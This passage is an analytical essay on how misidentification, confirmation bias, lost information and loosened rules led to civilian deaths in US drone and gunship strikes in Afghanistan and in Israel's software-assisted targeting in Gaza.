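The first official statement, ISAF Joint Command's *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan* (2010), described the targets as "suspected insurgents" but added that troops had found women and children at the scene. Sources still differ on the death toll. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's summary of the Army's findings, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Survivors also counted 23 dead, while other American military figures were 15 or 16, according to Swanson, an anti-war campaigner. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported "at least 15". The figure of 23 is more credible because the Army made 23 compensation payments for deaths.

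Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, blamed both the Predator crew and the command posts. He praised the ground commander's patience but found that the commander did not know who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. He also found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was harmless. One of his investigators found 13 places in the transcript where the crew had altered the analysts' assessments. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the war, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. McHale had no power to discipline an Air Force crew and could only ask the Air Force to investigate its own people.

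The crew's squadron commander replied that the controller had been "leaning extremely far forward" before the crew saw anything, and that the crew had kept their grumbling off the radio. The Air Force's own inquiry concluded that the pilot was right not to say whether the vehicles were flanking or evading, because he had reported their position and direction and interpreting them was the ground commander's job. The squadron commander was right that the error began with the controller, but the Air Force's argument is much weaker. The pilot had already gone beyond reporting positions when he told the controller about tactical movement and human shields. The ground commander also never received an assessment of whether the vehicles were flanking or evading, so he could not weigh one.

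The ground commander was overloaded with information, and McHale called him "overly tasked". By the time of the strike he was directing a village search in which his men had detained 70 people, while following radio intercepts and reports from several checkpoints. The Predator crew had only one convoy to watch and time to chat about it, and their errors came mostly from confirmation bias, not overload. Information lost between teams probably decided the outcome. The analysts had worked out that the vehicles were leaving, and staff in Kandahar had decided to stop them without bombing. Had either message reached the ground commander, he might well have waited, as he had already done for more than three hours.

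The rules may have encouraged the bias. In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses the case to challenge the belief that civilians are safe if soldiers comply with the law. The legal test gave the controller and crew in Uruzgan things to look for, such as weapons and tactical movement, and they were soon finding them. McHale concluded that the strike was within the rules of engagement, although it violated the intent of McChrystal's order to limit civilian deaths.

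### The white Toyota in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed scores of Afghans and 13 American troops at Kabul airport. Officials then received intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Khan (2023) reports in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* that on 29 August analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound and began to follow it.

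As many as six Reapers, a larger type of drone, were watching Kabul that morning for a newly formed strike team in Qatar, according to Coffee or Die, a magazine for veterans. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was 43 and worked for a Californian food charity, Nutrition and Education International. The team watched him run errands for about eight hours. Analysts decided that a package someone had loaded into the car contained explosives. They made the same mistake about containers of water, according to NationofChange's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (2023).

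A Reaper fired a Hellfire missile at the car as Ahmadi arrived home. The missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Footage that the New York Times later obtained shows a blurry figure in white beside a taller one in black in the courtyard as the car backs in. At least one child was visible about two minutes before the launch, a Pentagon official said, according to The Dallas Express, but nobody in the strike team noticed in time.

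The military held to its first guess after the strike, as it had in Uruzgan, where headquarters took nearly 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. In Kabul, analysts reported within minutes that civilians might be dead, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children had been killed, according to Central Command documents quoted in Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*. Yet officials said that day that they had "no indications" of civilian harm. Three days later General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" and said that it had killed an Islamic State helper. The Pentagon withdrew its defence of the strike on 17 September.

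Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved, and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no crime or negligence. All but one page of his report is secret. Central Command had begun a separate investigation and never finished it, but the New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages after a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Outsiders therefore know much less about who said what in Kabul than in Uruzgan, where they can read the crew's conversation minute by minute.

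### The defence of video

Said's explanation gives some reason to blame the video less. He told reporters that he had no reason to doubt the intelligence, and that the mistake was connecting it to "that house, and that car", as Janes quoted him. He also stressed that the team had little time, expected another massacre at the airport, and "truly believed" that it was preventing one. He called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing conclusions from it about drones in general. A defender could say much the same about Uruzgan, where the Taliban messages were real and the Americans had good reason to fear an attack.

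Neither error began with video. In both cases, real intelligence about an enemy was linked to the wrong vehicle, but watching the vehicle was supposed to test that link. Danger can explain why a commander fires when he is only fairly sure, but not why the Kabul team became surer after watching eight hours of errands. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that Said's own account raises doubts about the method, and the resemblance to Uruzgan makes it hard to accept that the Kabul strike was "unique".

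Defenders have a better argument when they point to strikes that video has prevented or delayed. Senior officers told the Los Angeles Times that drones had vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe. In September 2009, near the Afghan city of Kunduz, two American F-15 crews saw crowds on their screens around a pair of hijacked fuel tankers. They were reluctant to attack and offered to scatter the people by flying low. A German commander overruled them, and the bombs killed at least 60 civilians by the lowest estimate. The crews had read their screens correctly, as had the officers in Kandahar who decided not to bomb the convoy in Uruzgan.

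No one knows how many lives were saved because a crew looked again and held fire. Gregory cites a study of military records from 2010 and 2011, which found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely as strikes by conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Commanders may have sent drones after different targets, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the video. Drones also released only about 5% of the bombs and missiles in those years. Much of their influence came from watching while other aircraft attacked, as in Uruzgan.

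### Whether longer watching helped

A few months before the Uruzgan strike, a commander of American drones said, "Time is not our enemy. We own time." Watching the convoy for longer did give the Americans more evidence that it was harmless. They saw children but no heavy weapons, and the convoy drove a long way in the wrong direction. But the controller and the Predator crew became more certain that it was hostile.

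Watching someone for longer can make analysts more certain without giving them any real evidence. Suppose the odds that a driver is a bomber are 1 to 100, and that his ordinary acts, such as parking or loading a box, are equally likely whether he is a bomber or not. Seeing these acts should leave the odds unchanged. But if suspicious analysts treat each one as 1.5 times as likely to come from a bomber, they will put the chance that he is one at 37% after ten acts and 97% after 20. A short look would have left them unsure. Laboratory studies have also found that extra information can raise confidence more than accuracy.

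Arriving late may have helped Cowan, because he had not built up this false certainty. But the colonel in Bagram also arrived late, and he misjudged the convoy more badly than almost anyone. Unlike the colonel, Cowan asked for a measurement that could have proved the first guess wrong. The lead analyst, who had watched for hours, made the same kind of check when she compared the convoy's route with the roads to Khod.

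Without the Predator, the ground commander would probably not have attacked the convoy. He and the controller thought they needed better identification before firing, and he wanted the vehicles closer. Once the gunship had left, he would have waited at Khod, and the vehicles would never have come. But the gunship might have fired before it left, and its commander had asked for the drone partly to avoid firing blind. So the video may have prevented one attack on these people and then helped cause another. In Kabul, the team would have had no reason to choose Ahmadi's car if drones had not followed it. But without any surveillance, the guards at the airport might have had to recognise the next bomber at the gate.

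### A challenge team

Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians beforehand. One way to counter confirmation bias is to use a red team, whose job is to argue before a strike that the target is innocent.

In Uruzgan, some people did this without being asked. The analysts and Cowan were right about the most important points, but they did not change the outcome because they could not reach the man who gave the order. A formal team would have helped only if it could speak to him directly and make him wait. A radio link between Hurlburt Field in Florida and the controller might have been enough. Hurlburt doubled its staff on the mission during the night, but that was not enough because the crew kept filtering what the analysts reported.

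In Kabul, a challenge team could have asked how many white Corollas were in the city and what an aid worker's day would look like from the air. Someone whose only task was to search the courtyard for civilians would have had only about two minutes to spot the child and stop the launch, though a Patriot crew gets much less. The team might still have failed. Its members would have heard the same warning about a white Corolla and seen the same blurry pictures, so they could have come to share the belief they were supposed to challenge. They would also have been held responsible if a delay let a real bomber through.

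Being allowed to object does not oblige anyone to do so. After an American strike near El Buur in Somalia, an Army inquiry in 2018 recommended reminding analysts that accuracy matters more than speed. The file, published as The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, also states that everyone in the operations center may "speak up at any point". The Kabul strike came three years later. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Shoot Dont Shoot* (2021) describes a training course on decisions with grave consequences, built around three case studies, and calls it a great success. Such a course might teach a pilot to notice when he has started explaining away the evidence, but he would still need to pass on the analysts' objection even if he disagreed with it.

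## The Kunduz hospital strike of 2015, where information was missing

The Predator over Uruzgan sent its video to analysts and headquarters staff, some of whom saw that the convoy was harmless. The American gunship that attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz on 3 October 2015 could not send its video to anyone because its satellite link had failed. Its crew did not have the list of places they must not attack, and the controller directing them could not see the target. Kunduz is a much better example than Uruzgan for the view that armed forces kill civilians because they know too little.

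The hospital belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity also called Doctors Without Borders. The attack killed 42 people, 14 of them staff, according to MSF (2016). Major General William Hickman's investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses, and CENTCOM (2016) released a redacted version of their report in April 2016.

### How the crew came to aim at the hospital

The Taliban had captured Kunduz days earlier, and a small US Special Forces team was helping Afghan troops retake it. That night the Afghans planned to advance on a compound of Afghanistan's intelligence service, the National Directorate of Security. They believed the Taliban were using the compound as a command post. Their air support would be an AC-130, a transport aircraft converted into a gunship that circles its target and fires cannon from one side.

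The crew took off an hour early, with only a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates. The US Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a training briefing about the strike, describes this as "not unusual", because crews expected to receive the rest electronically on the way. Then the satellite link failed, which cut off the text chat and the video feed to headquarters. Leaving without a full briefing had seemed safe because the network usually worked. If the crew had expected to have no link, they would have had more reason to collect the no-strike list before take-off.

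The crew believed someone had fired a shoulder-launched missile at them over Kunduz, and they moved away. The Washington Times (2015) gave the distance as eight miles. The controller on the ground radioed the correct coordinates of the intelligence compound, but when the crew entered them, the aircraft's sensors turned to an open field.

The cause was probably geometry. A gunship's computer uses the aircraft's own position and the target's coordinates to work out which way to turn the camera. A small error in that angle matters more at long range, and more still when the camera looks across the ground at a shallow slant. For an aircraft at height h and distance R from the target, an angular error δ, in radians, shifts the camera's aim along the ground by roughly:

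shift ≈ δR²/h

Suppose the aircraft is 4 kilometres up and the camera's pointing error is 0.3 degrees (both figures are invented). From 5.7 kilometres away, the camera will point about 40 metres from the target, close enough to show the right compound. From 16.5 kilometres, it will point about 360 metres away. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said the field was more than 300 metres from the intended building. Unlike in the Kandahar accident, where a bomb flew accurately to the wrong coordinates, the coordinates at Kunduz were right and the camera pointed away from them.

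The crew rightly concluded that an empty field was not a command post, so they looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital. They asked the controller to describe the target. He could not see it, and his video receiver was not working, so he passed on what the Afghan soldiers told him. That description fitted the hospital, about 400 metres from the compound, well enough, but the Department of Defense conceded in its briefing that it could have fitted numerous buildings in Kunduz.

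The crew watched the hospital for more than an hour and saw several people walking about, none of whom seemed armed. When the aircraft returned to a closer orbit, its system pointed to the intelligence compound, as it should have done from the start. The crew now had two possible targets and consulted the ground force again. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* records that after this exchange they turned their weapons back to the hospital.

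The aircrew asked again for confirmation, and the controller replied "affirm". He told them to hit a T-shaped building and anyone who ran from it. They opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., first on the hospital's main building and then on groups of people fleeing.

Nearly all the information that could have stopped the attack existed somewhere in the force.

| Information | Who had it | Why it did not stop the attack |
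|---|---|---|
| The hospital's coordinates | Headquarters, on the no-strike list | The crew had no ready access to the list |
| What the intelligence compound looked like | The Afghan soldiers | It reached the crew as a vague, second-hand description |
| What the crew was aiming at | The crew | No video reached the controller or headquarters |
| That the controller could not see the target | The controller | The crew assumed that he could |

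Campbell told reporters that a minute before firing, the crew radioed their headquarters at Bagram with the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice the match. MSF began telephoning American officials at about 2:19, but the order to stop took until about 2:38 to pass through several levels of command.

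### Whether trusting the machine would have saved the hospital

Accepting either sensor reading that night would have spared the hospital. With the first, the crew would have had only a field to shoot at, and would probably have asked the controller to check the coordinates. With the later one, they would have attacked the compound the Afghans meant, which might have killed other civilians but not the hospital's patients and staff.

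The crew's distrust of the system was sensible at first, because the system had been wrong when the aircraft was too far away, but it became a mistake once the aircraft moved closer. Suppose the crew thought the odds were four to one that the hospital was the target, because it matched the description. Suppose also that, from close range, the system would point to the compound 95% of the time if the compound was the target and 5% of the time if the hospital was. After the new reading, they should have put the chance that the target was the compound at 83%. Even if they had trusted the system much less, with figures of 80% and 20%, they should have put that chance at 50%, which is no basis for firing. The crew's preference for the description resembles algorithm aversion, which experimenters have induced by letting people watch a program make mistakes.

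The Kandahar accident showed that "trust the machine" is a bad general rule. A crew with two conflicting answers does better to hold fire until it knows why they conflict. The gunship's crew had time to find out, since they had been circling for more than an hour and had seen no hostile act from the building. To their credit, they asked several times, but the man they asked had less information than they did, and his "affirm" meant only that he still wanted the target attacked. Asking whether he could see the building would have been more useful than asking whether it was the target.

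Of the missing inputs, the no-strike list was the most likely to have prevented the strike. MSF had supplied the correct coordinates and American staff had entered them properly. Checking the target against the list didn't require anyone to interpret blurry figures, and the crew would surely have believed the list if it had shown that their target was a hospital. Headquarters had both sets of coordinates and missed the match, which weakens this argument, though its staff had only a minute and thought that troops needed urgent help. A routine check an hour earlier would have had a much better chance of finding the match. Software could make the comparison instantly, and the use of AI to check target lists became a subject of debate after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

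Working video might have helped less. The controller had never seen the compound, so he might have looked at pictures of the hospital and agreed that they matched the description of the target. Headquarters staff might have recognised the building, but they could also have missed it, as a colonel in Uruzgan with a good video feed failed to notice which way a convoy was driving.

The hospital was one of the few lit buildings in a dark city, according to The Intercept's *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (2016). Lights and unarmed people are more typical of a hospital than of a command post expecting an attack. However, neither the ground force nor the crew knew that Kunduz had an MSF hospital, so they had no reason to consider that this might be one. CENTCOM found that the crew could not readily see any recognised medical symbol at night. The Washington Times reported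 that the staff had laid MSF's flag flat on the roof, where it was presumably of little use in the dark.

### MSF's objections

The American account changed several times in the first days, according to statements collected by the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group. On the day of the attack, a military spokesman said the strike might have caused "collateral damage" to a medical facility near the target. The Pentagon then said that the insurgents had been firing on American troops. Two days later, Campbell withdrew that claim and said that Afghan forces had asked for the strike.

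MSF did not accept the later account as complete either. It responded to the investigation with ten questions, including who could see the intended target, how many warnings Afghan special forces had given during the attack, and why nobody had called it off. The Department of Defense briefing answers the first in part: the American ground force could not see the target. MSF also disputed the length of the attack, which was 30 minutes by CENTCOM's times but about an hour according to MSF's internal review of November 2015. CENTCOM's investigators counted at least 30 dead and acknowledged MSF's later figure of 42 without verifying it. MSF's figure is more credible because the hospital knew its own patients and staff.

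CENTCOM and MSF disagreed more deeply about what kind of failure this was. CENTCOM attributed the attack to human errors, "compounded by process and equipment failures". Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime, a label CENTCOM said was "typically reserved for intentional acts". The investigation named 16 service members for possible discipline. Their commanders chose reprimands, removal from command, counselling and retraining, and no one faced a court martial. MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, called the attack the result of an "uncontrolled military operation", and its general director, Christopher Stokes, called it gross negligence. MSF had asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body set up under the Geneva Conventions, but the American and Afghan governments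 never consented.

MSF asked who was responsible for calling off an attack by a gunship that had lost its essential communications over a densely populated area. The crew knew that their link was down and that they had no no-strike list. Commanders could have had a rule that an aircraft in that condition does not fire in a city unless troops are about to be overrun. Such a rule would probably have saved the hospital even without the link or the list. It would also have carried a risk, because the Americans on the ground were exhausted, short of ammunition and under sporadic heavy fire, and on another night they might have needed the gunship to survive.

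### Misidentification as a cause of civilian deaths

Kunduz is one case, but Larry Lewis, who worked with the Pentagon for more than a decade on preventing civilian casualties, has tried to count their causes across whole wars. In a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that advises the American military, he attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. His examples are mostly small incidents, including one in which troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men and another in which a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

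Lewis and Ilachinski's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) broadened the analysis to several thousand incidents. CNA's short version, which has the same title (2021), sorts them into two types of misidentification and three types of collateral damage, in which an attack on a real target also harms civilians. CNA's later *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* examined more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of operations and found that each followed at least one of 12 pathways to harm.

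These studies support the view that wrongful killings result more often from too little information than from too much. The sniper had only a rifle sight and a few seconds, and a better view of the farmer would probably have helped. Shootings like this leave little record, so anyone relying on the famous cases will overestimate how often rich information leads to mistakes.

But the figure of one half counts misidentifications, which have several causes. Lewis's examples include a helicopter crew that attacked a convoy carrying women and children because it expected an attack, much as in Uruzgan, where the Americans had hours of video. It is also too easy to call any mistake a lack of information, since some further fact would nearly always have prevented it. It is more useful to separate facts that nobody in the force had, which better sensors might supply, from facts that somebody had but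 the shooter did not. The case of the farmer in the ditch belongs to the first group, while Kunduz belongs mostly to the second, and the remedy there was a list, a working radio procedure and someone with time to check. Lewis himself does not rely on equipment alone. In an interview after the Kabul strike, PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, he argued that the same patterns kept recurring because the system had flaws.

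### The tactical directives in Afghanistan

Air strikes in Afghanistan became much less deadly for civilians for a time. In July 2009 General McChrystal issued a tactical directive that sharply restricted air strikes on houses and told commanders to consider withdrawing instead. General David Petraeus, his successor in 2010, kept the aim of reducing civilian deaths "to an absolute minimum" but put more stress on the duty to protect troops. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 552 civilian deaths from air strikes in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, although the number of American troops roughly tripled over that time.

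Aircraft released more weapons in 2010 than in 2009, about 5,100 compared with 4,200 by the US Air Force's count, but civilian deaths per hundred weapons fell from roughly nine to three. Crews and commanders had become better at choosing when and where to attack. The directives may have caused this improvement, but the number of surveillance flights was also rising quickly, and the two effects cannot be separated using yearly totals.

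Shootings at checkpoints and from convoys help to separate the effect of the directives from that of better sensors. In these "escalation of force" incidents, soldiers fire at a driver or pedestrian who comes too close and does not stop, and drones have little to do with the decision. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of civilian casualties caused by the international force, cites a finding that casualties from these incidents fell by 50% after the directives. Better sensors are unlikely to explain the drop, although training and clearer warning signals may have contributed. The study calls the evidence preliminary, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes in the war.

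In 2017 the United States relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan, and by 2019 the United Nations mission was counting 700 civilian deaths a year from American and Afghan government air strikes combined. American drones and cameras had not become worse since 2010. The comparison is rough, because the Americans were dropping more bombs and the Afghan air force was now flying its own attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Operational Errors and Civilian Casualties* (2025) examines the move to aerial warfare after 2014 and blames poor intelligence, pattern-based targeting and weak accountability, so it too combines missing information with the way forces used the information they had.

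The rules probably helped more than the sensors, though each made the other more useful. A crew can more easily obey an order to wait when a camera keeps the suspect in view. The gunship commander in Uruzgan, for example, asked for a Predator instead of firing. Without such an order, a camera gives a crew no particular reason to wait. The crew over Kunduz had watched the wrong building for an hour without changing its mind.

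How long a crew can watch before firing also depends on the enemy. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) examines how to protect civilians in a much bigger war, because a 2022 Pentagon plan commits American forces to be ready to do so in any setting. Few aircraft could circle a city for an hour against an army with modern air defences. At Kunduz, a single suspected missile drove the gunship so far out that its sensors missed the right building.

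## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

In Gaza in late 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reviewed thousands of people and buildings that software had picked out. One officer remembers spending about 20 seconds on each person, whereas the gunship crew over Kunduz watched one building for more than an hour before firing. Israel was at war with Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza and had led the 7 October attack, in which gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli commanders loosened their rules on killing civilians the day of the attack, so it is hard to tell how many of the later deaths the software caused.

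### What the systems do

Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy? alerts an officer when a person on a list seems to have come home. Much of what outsiders know about Lavender and Where's Daddy? comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous. Two larger newspaper investigations followed. The New York Times's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Washington Post's investigation, also carried by the NZ Herald, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems.

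According to Abraham's officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program then looked for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) identify the method as positive-unlabeled learning. The program has examples of confirmed militants but none of confirmed civilians, so it measures how closely everyone else resembles the militants. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses can raise a person's score. Someone then sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

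Some of the best-known figures have much better support than others.

| Figure | Who gave it | Confirmation or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people on Lavender's list | Four of Abraham's officers | The army denies that it had a kill list |
| Errors in about 10% of cases | Abraham's officers, describing an internal check | Rests on the officers' word |
| About 20 seconds to review a person | One senior officer, "B.", about his own work | Someone else told the Post that at times staff checked only that the target was male |
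| 15 or 20 civilians allowed per junior fighter | Two of Abraham's officers | Kingsley reported a military order allowing up to 20 |
| 100 new targets a day with the Gospel, against 50 a year before | Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff | He said it publicly |
| 12,000 targets bombed with the Gospel's help by 2 November 2023 | The army, in a press release | Official figure |

### The army's account

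The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. In April 2024, it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". IDF (2024), a public statement the army updated in October 2026, gives a longer account. Under the army's procedures, an analyst must independently examine anything the tools suggest, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike before ordering it. The army maintains that the tools reduce errors and are never the sole basis for a target.

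The army's denial about prediction is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage obtained by +972 Magazine. Three people also described Lavender's scores to the Post. But the soldiers who spoke to Kingsley described Lavender as a database of suspects' phone numbers and home addresses, which is closer to the army's description. The name may cover both a database and a scoring program that feeds it. There was early scepticism about the Gospel too. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, called it unlikely that even the Israeli army was using a system as sophisticated and autonomous as the reports suggested.

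On verification, the army mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, it was enough that Lavender listed him. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. The Post's sources said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some soldiers then skipped even that. Most likely, the army did require verification and some units ignored the requirement. No published evidence establishes how many strikes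 resulted.

### The arithmetic of review

A faster list leaves less time for each name unless the staff grows with it:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each reviewer has) ÷ targets

Suppose an invented team of ten reviewers, each with 480 minutes in a shift.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target | Reviewers needed for 48 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 480 | 1 |
| 100 | 48 | 10 |
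| 1,000 | 4.8 | 100 |

The increase is far larger by Kohavi's figures. A hundred targets a day is 36,500 a year, 730 times the earlier 50 a year. If staffing stayed the same, a target that once got 40 hours of work would get just over three minutes.

The software does much of the searching, so its defenders can argue that a reviewer needs less time for an equally good check. A former officer told the Post that the tools compressed a week's work into 30 minutes, an 80-fold reduction if a week means 40 hours. Even if that reduction applied to every target, the army would have needed about nine times as many reviewers to keep up with a 730-fold increase. The officer was talking about tasks such as searching satellite images for buried rocket launchers, and the reduction on other work was probably smaller.

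Workload doesn't fully explain the 20-second checks. B. said he did dozens a day. Sixty would take 20 minutes, a small part of a shift, though he presumably had other work for each target, such as estimating how many civilians were nearby. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock and that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. B. said the checks got shorter because Lavender was usually right, and another officer argued that a junior militant did not merit the "manpower and time". Their commanders had decided how much care a low-ranking suspect deserved, so extra staff might have produced more targets rather than longer checks.

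A longer check would not have helped much either. Officers listened to find out whether the suspect was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a female voice meant a mistake. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Listening for a man's voice could not catch those mistakes.

The system also made it hard for commanders to see which targets needed more scrutiny. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew.

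### What a 10% error rate means

According to officers Abraham interviewed, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. The number of deaths from these errors could be much lower, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, or higher, because many of these men lived with their families, who could be killed in the same attack.

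With a sample of 400, sampling error alone would probably put the true error rate between 7% and 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 names. But the list kept changing after the check. B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets his unit attacked people with lower scores, and that commanders "really shouted" for more. People who qualify only under a lower threshold resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them will be civilians. Suppose 30,000 names met the tested threshold, 10% of them wrongly, and a lower threshold added 7,000 more, 40% of them wrongly. The list would then contain 5,800 wrong names, an error rate of nearly 16%.

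Militants are a small share of Gaza's population, so a slight rise in the share of civilians wrongly marked can make a list like this much less accurate. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that an army database journalists obtained in 2025 names 47,653 people as militants, about 2% of the population. For a list of 37,000 to be 90% correct, Lavender could wrongly mark only about one civilian in 600. If it found the same number of militants but wrongly marked one civilian in 200, a quarter of the names would be wrong.

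It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, and a source who had worked with Lavender's data team said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the staff used the same loose definition of a "Hamas operative", they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. They also had to rely on army intelligence to judge each case. Six officers told Kingsley that the databases were sometimes out of date, so the same old record could have caused both the software and the person checking it to make the same mistake. Phones changed hands more often as families fled, so the results of a check done in October would have become less reliable each week.

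### Separating the tool from the policy

Even a perfect list would have led to many civilian deaths. One of Abraham's officers gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If 100 out of 1,000 such strikes targeted the wrong man, the 900 correct strikes would kill 9,000 civilians and the 100 mistaken ones would kill 1,100, because the target would also be a civilian. Removing every error from the list would prevent about 11% of the civilian deaths, while a rule against bombing junior fighters at home with their families would prevent nearly all of them.

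The army loosened its rules for strikes before it relied on Lavender. Kingsley reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and had seldom accepted a risk to ten or more. An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the army removed that limit two days later.

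The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, comes close to showing the effect of the new policy without the new software, because the army had known who he was for years and did not need a machine to identify him. When it targeted him at home in 2014, it telephoned the neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023, it hit his siblings' house with a precision-guided bomb, without warning, while he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his family.

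The best argument for blaming the software is that it enabled officers to target junior fighters. Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war, and B. said that his side "didn't know who the junior operatives were". Permission to kill 20 civilians along with a junior fighter was of little use to officers who didn't know who the fighters were or where they lived. The air force had also used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Lavender supplied the names, and Where's Daddy? alerted officers when to strike.

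The officers Abraham interviewed disagreed about how long this lasted. One said that the mass bombing of junior fighters took place only in the first week or two of the war. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks, so if this officer was right, much of the mass bombing came before formal approval. Another officer said that the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking systems a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza.

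There is no single correct way to divide the blame for civilian deaths between targeting software and the rules for strikes, because the number of civilians killed is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number who die in each. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill one civilian each. Software that allows ten times as many strikes would raise the total from 100 to 1,000, and so would a rule that leads to ten times as many deaths per strike. Together they would raise it to 10,000. Most of that increase comes from the combination, and removing either cause would prevent 9,000 deaths.

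Later events suggest that the rules strongly affected the bombing while the software was still in use. B. recalled that when commanders cut the limit from 15 civilians to five, attacking became "really difficult" because whole families were at home. Commanders then raised the limit again. On 5 November the army began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in most strikes on junior fighters, and by late January it required permission for nearly all such strikes. Israel used almost 15,000 bombs and other munitions a month in October and November 2023, but fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. The army was also trying to save ammunition, so the new limits do not account for the whole decline, but commanders could clearly reduce the bombing without giving up the software.

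Automation did more direct harm when officers used it to estimate how many civilians were in a building. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with prewar levels. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. On 16 November 2023 an air strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house in Gaza City, where 16 people had lived before the war. If a fifth of the area's phones were still active (a hypothetical figure), the model would have predicted about three people in the house. There were 52 inside because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 died.

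In earlier campaigns, officers had commonly watched the specific building, a slower method that could have revealed a crowded house. American special operations officers warned the Israelis from November that the model was producing badly wrong estimates. A limit of 20 civilians does not prevent a strike on a house holding 52 if the estimate is three. Here the software probably led to a worse judgment than the older method would have under the same rules.

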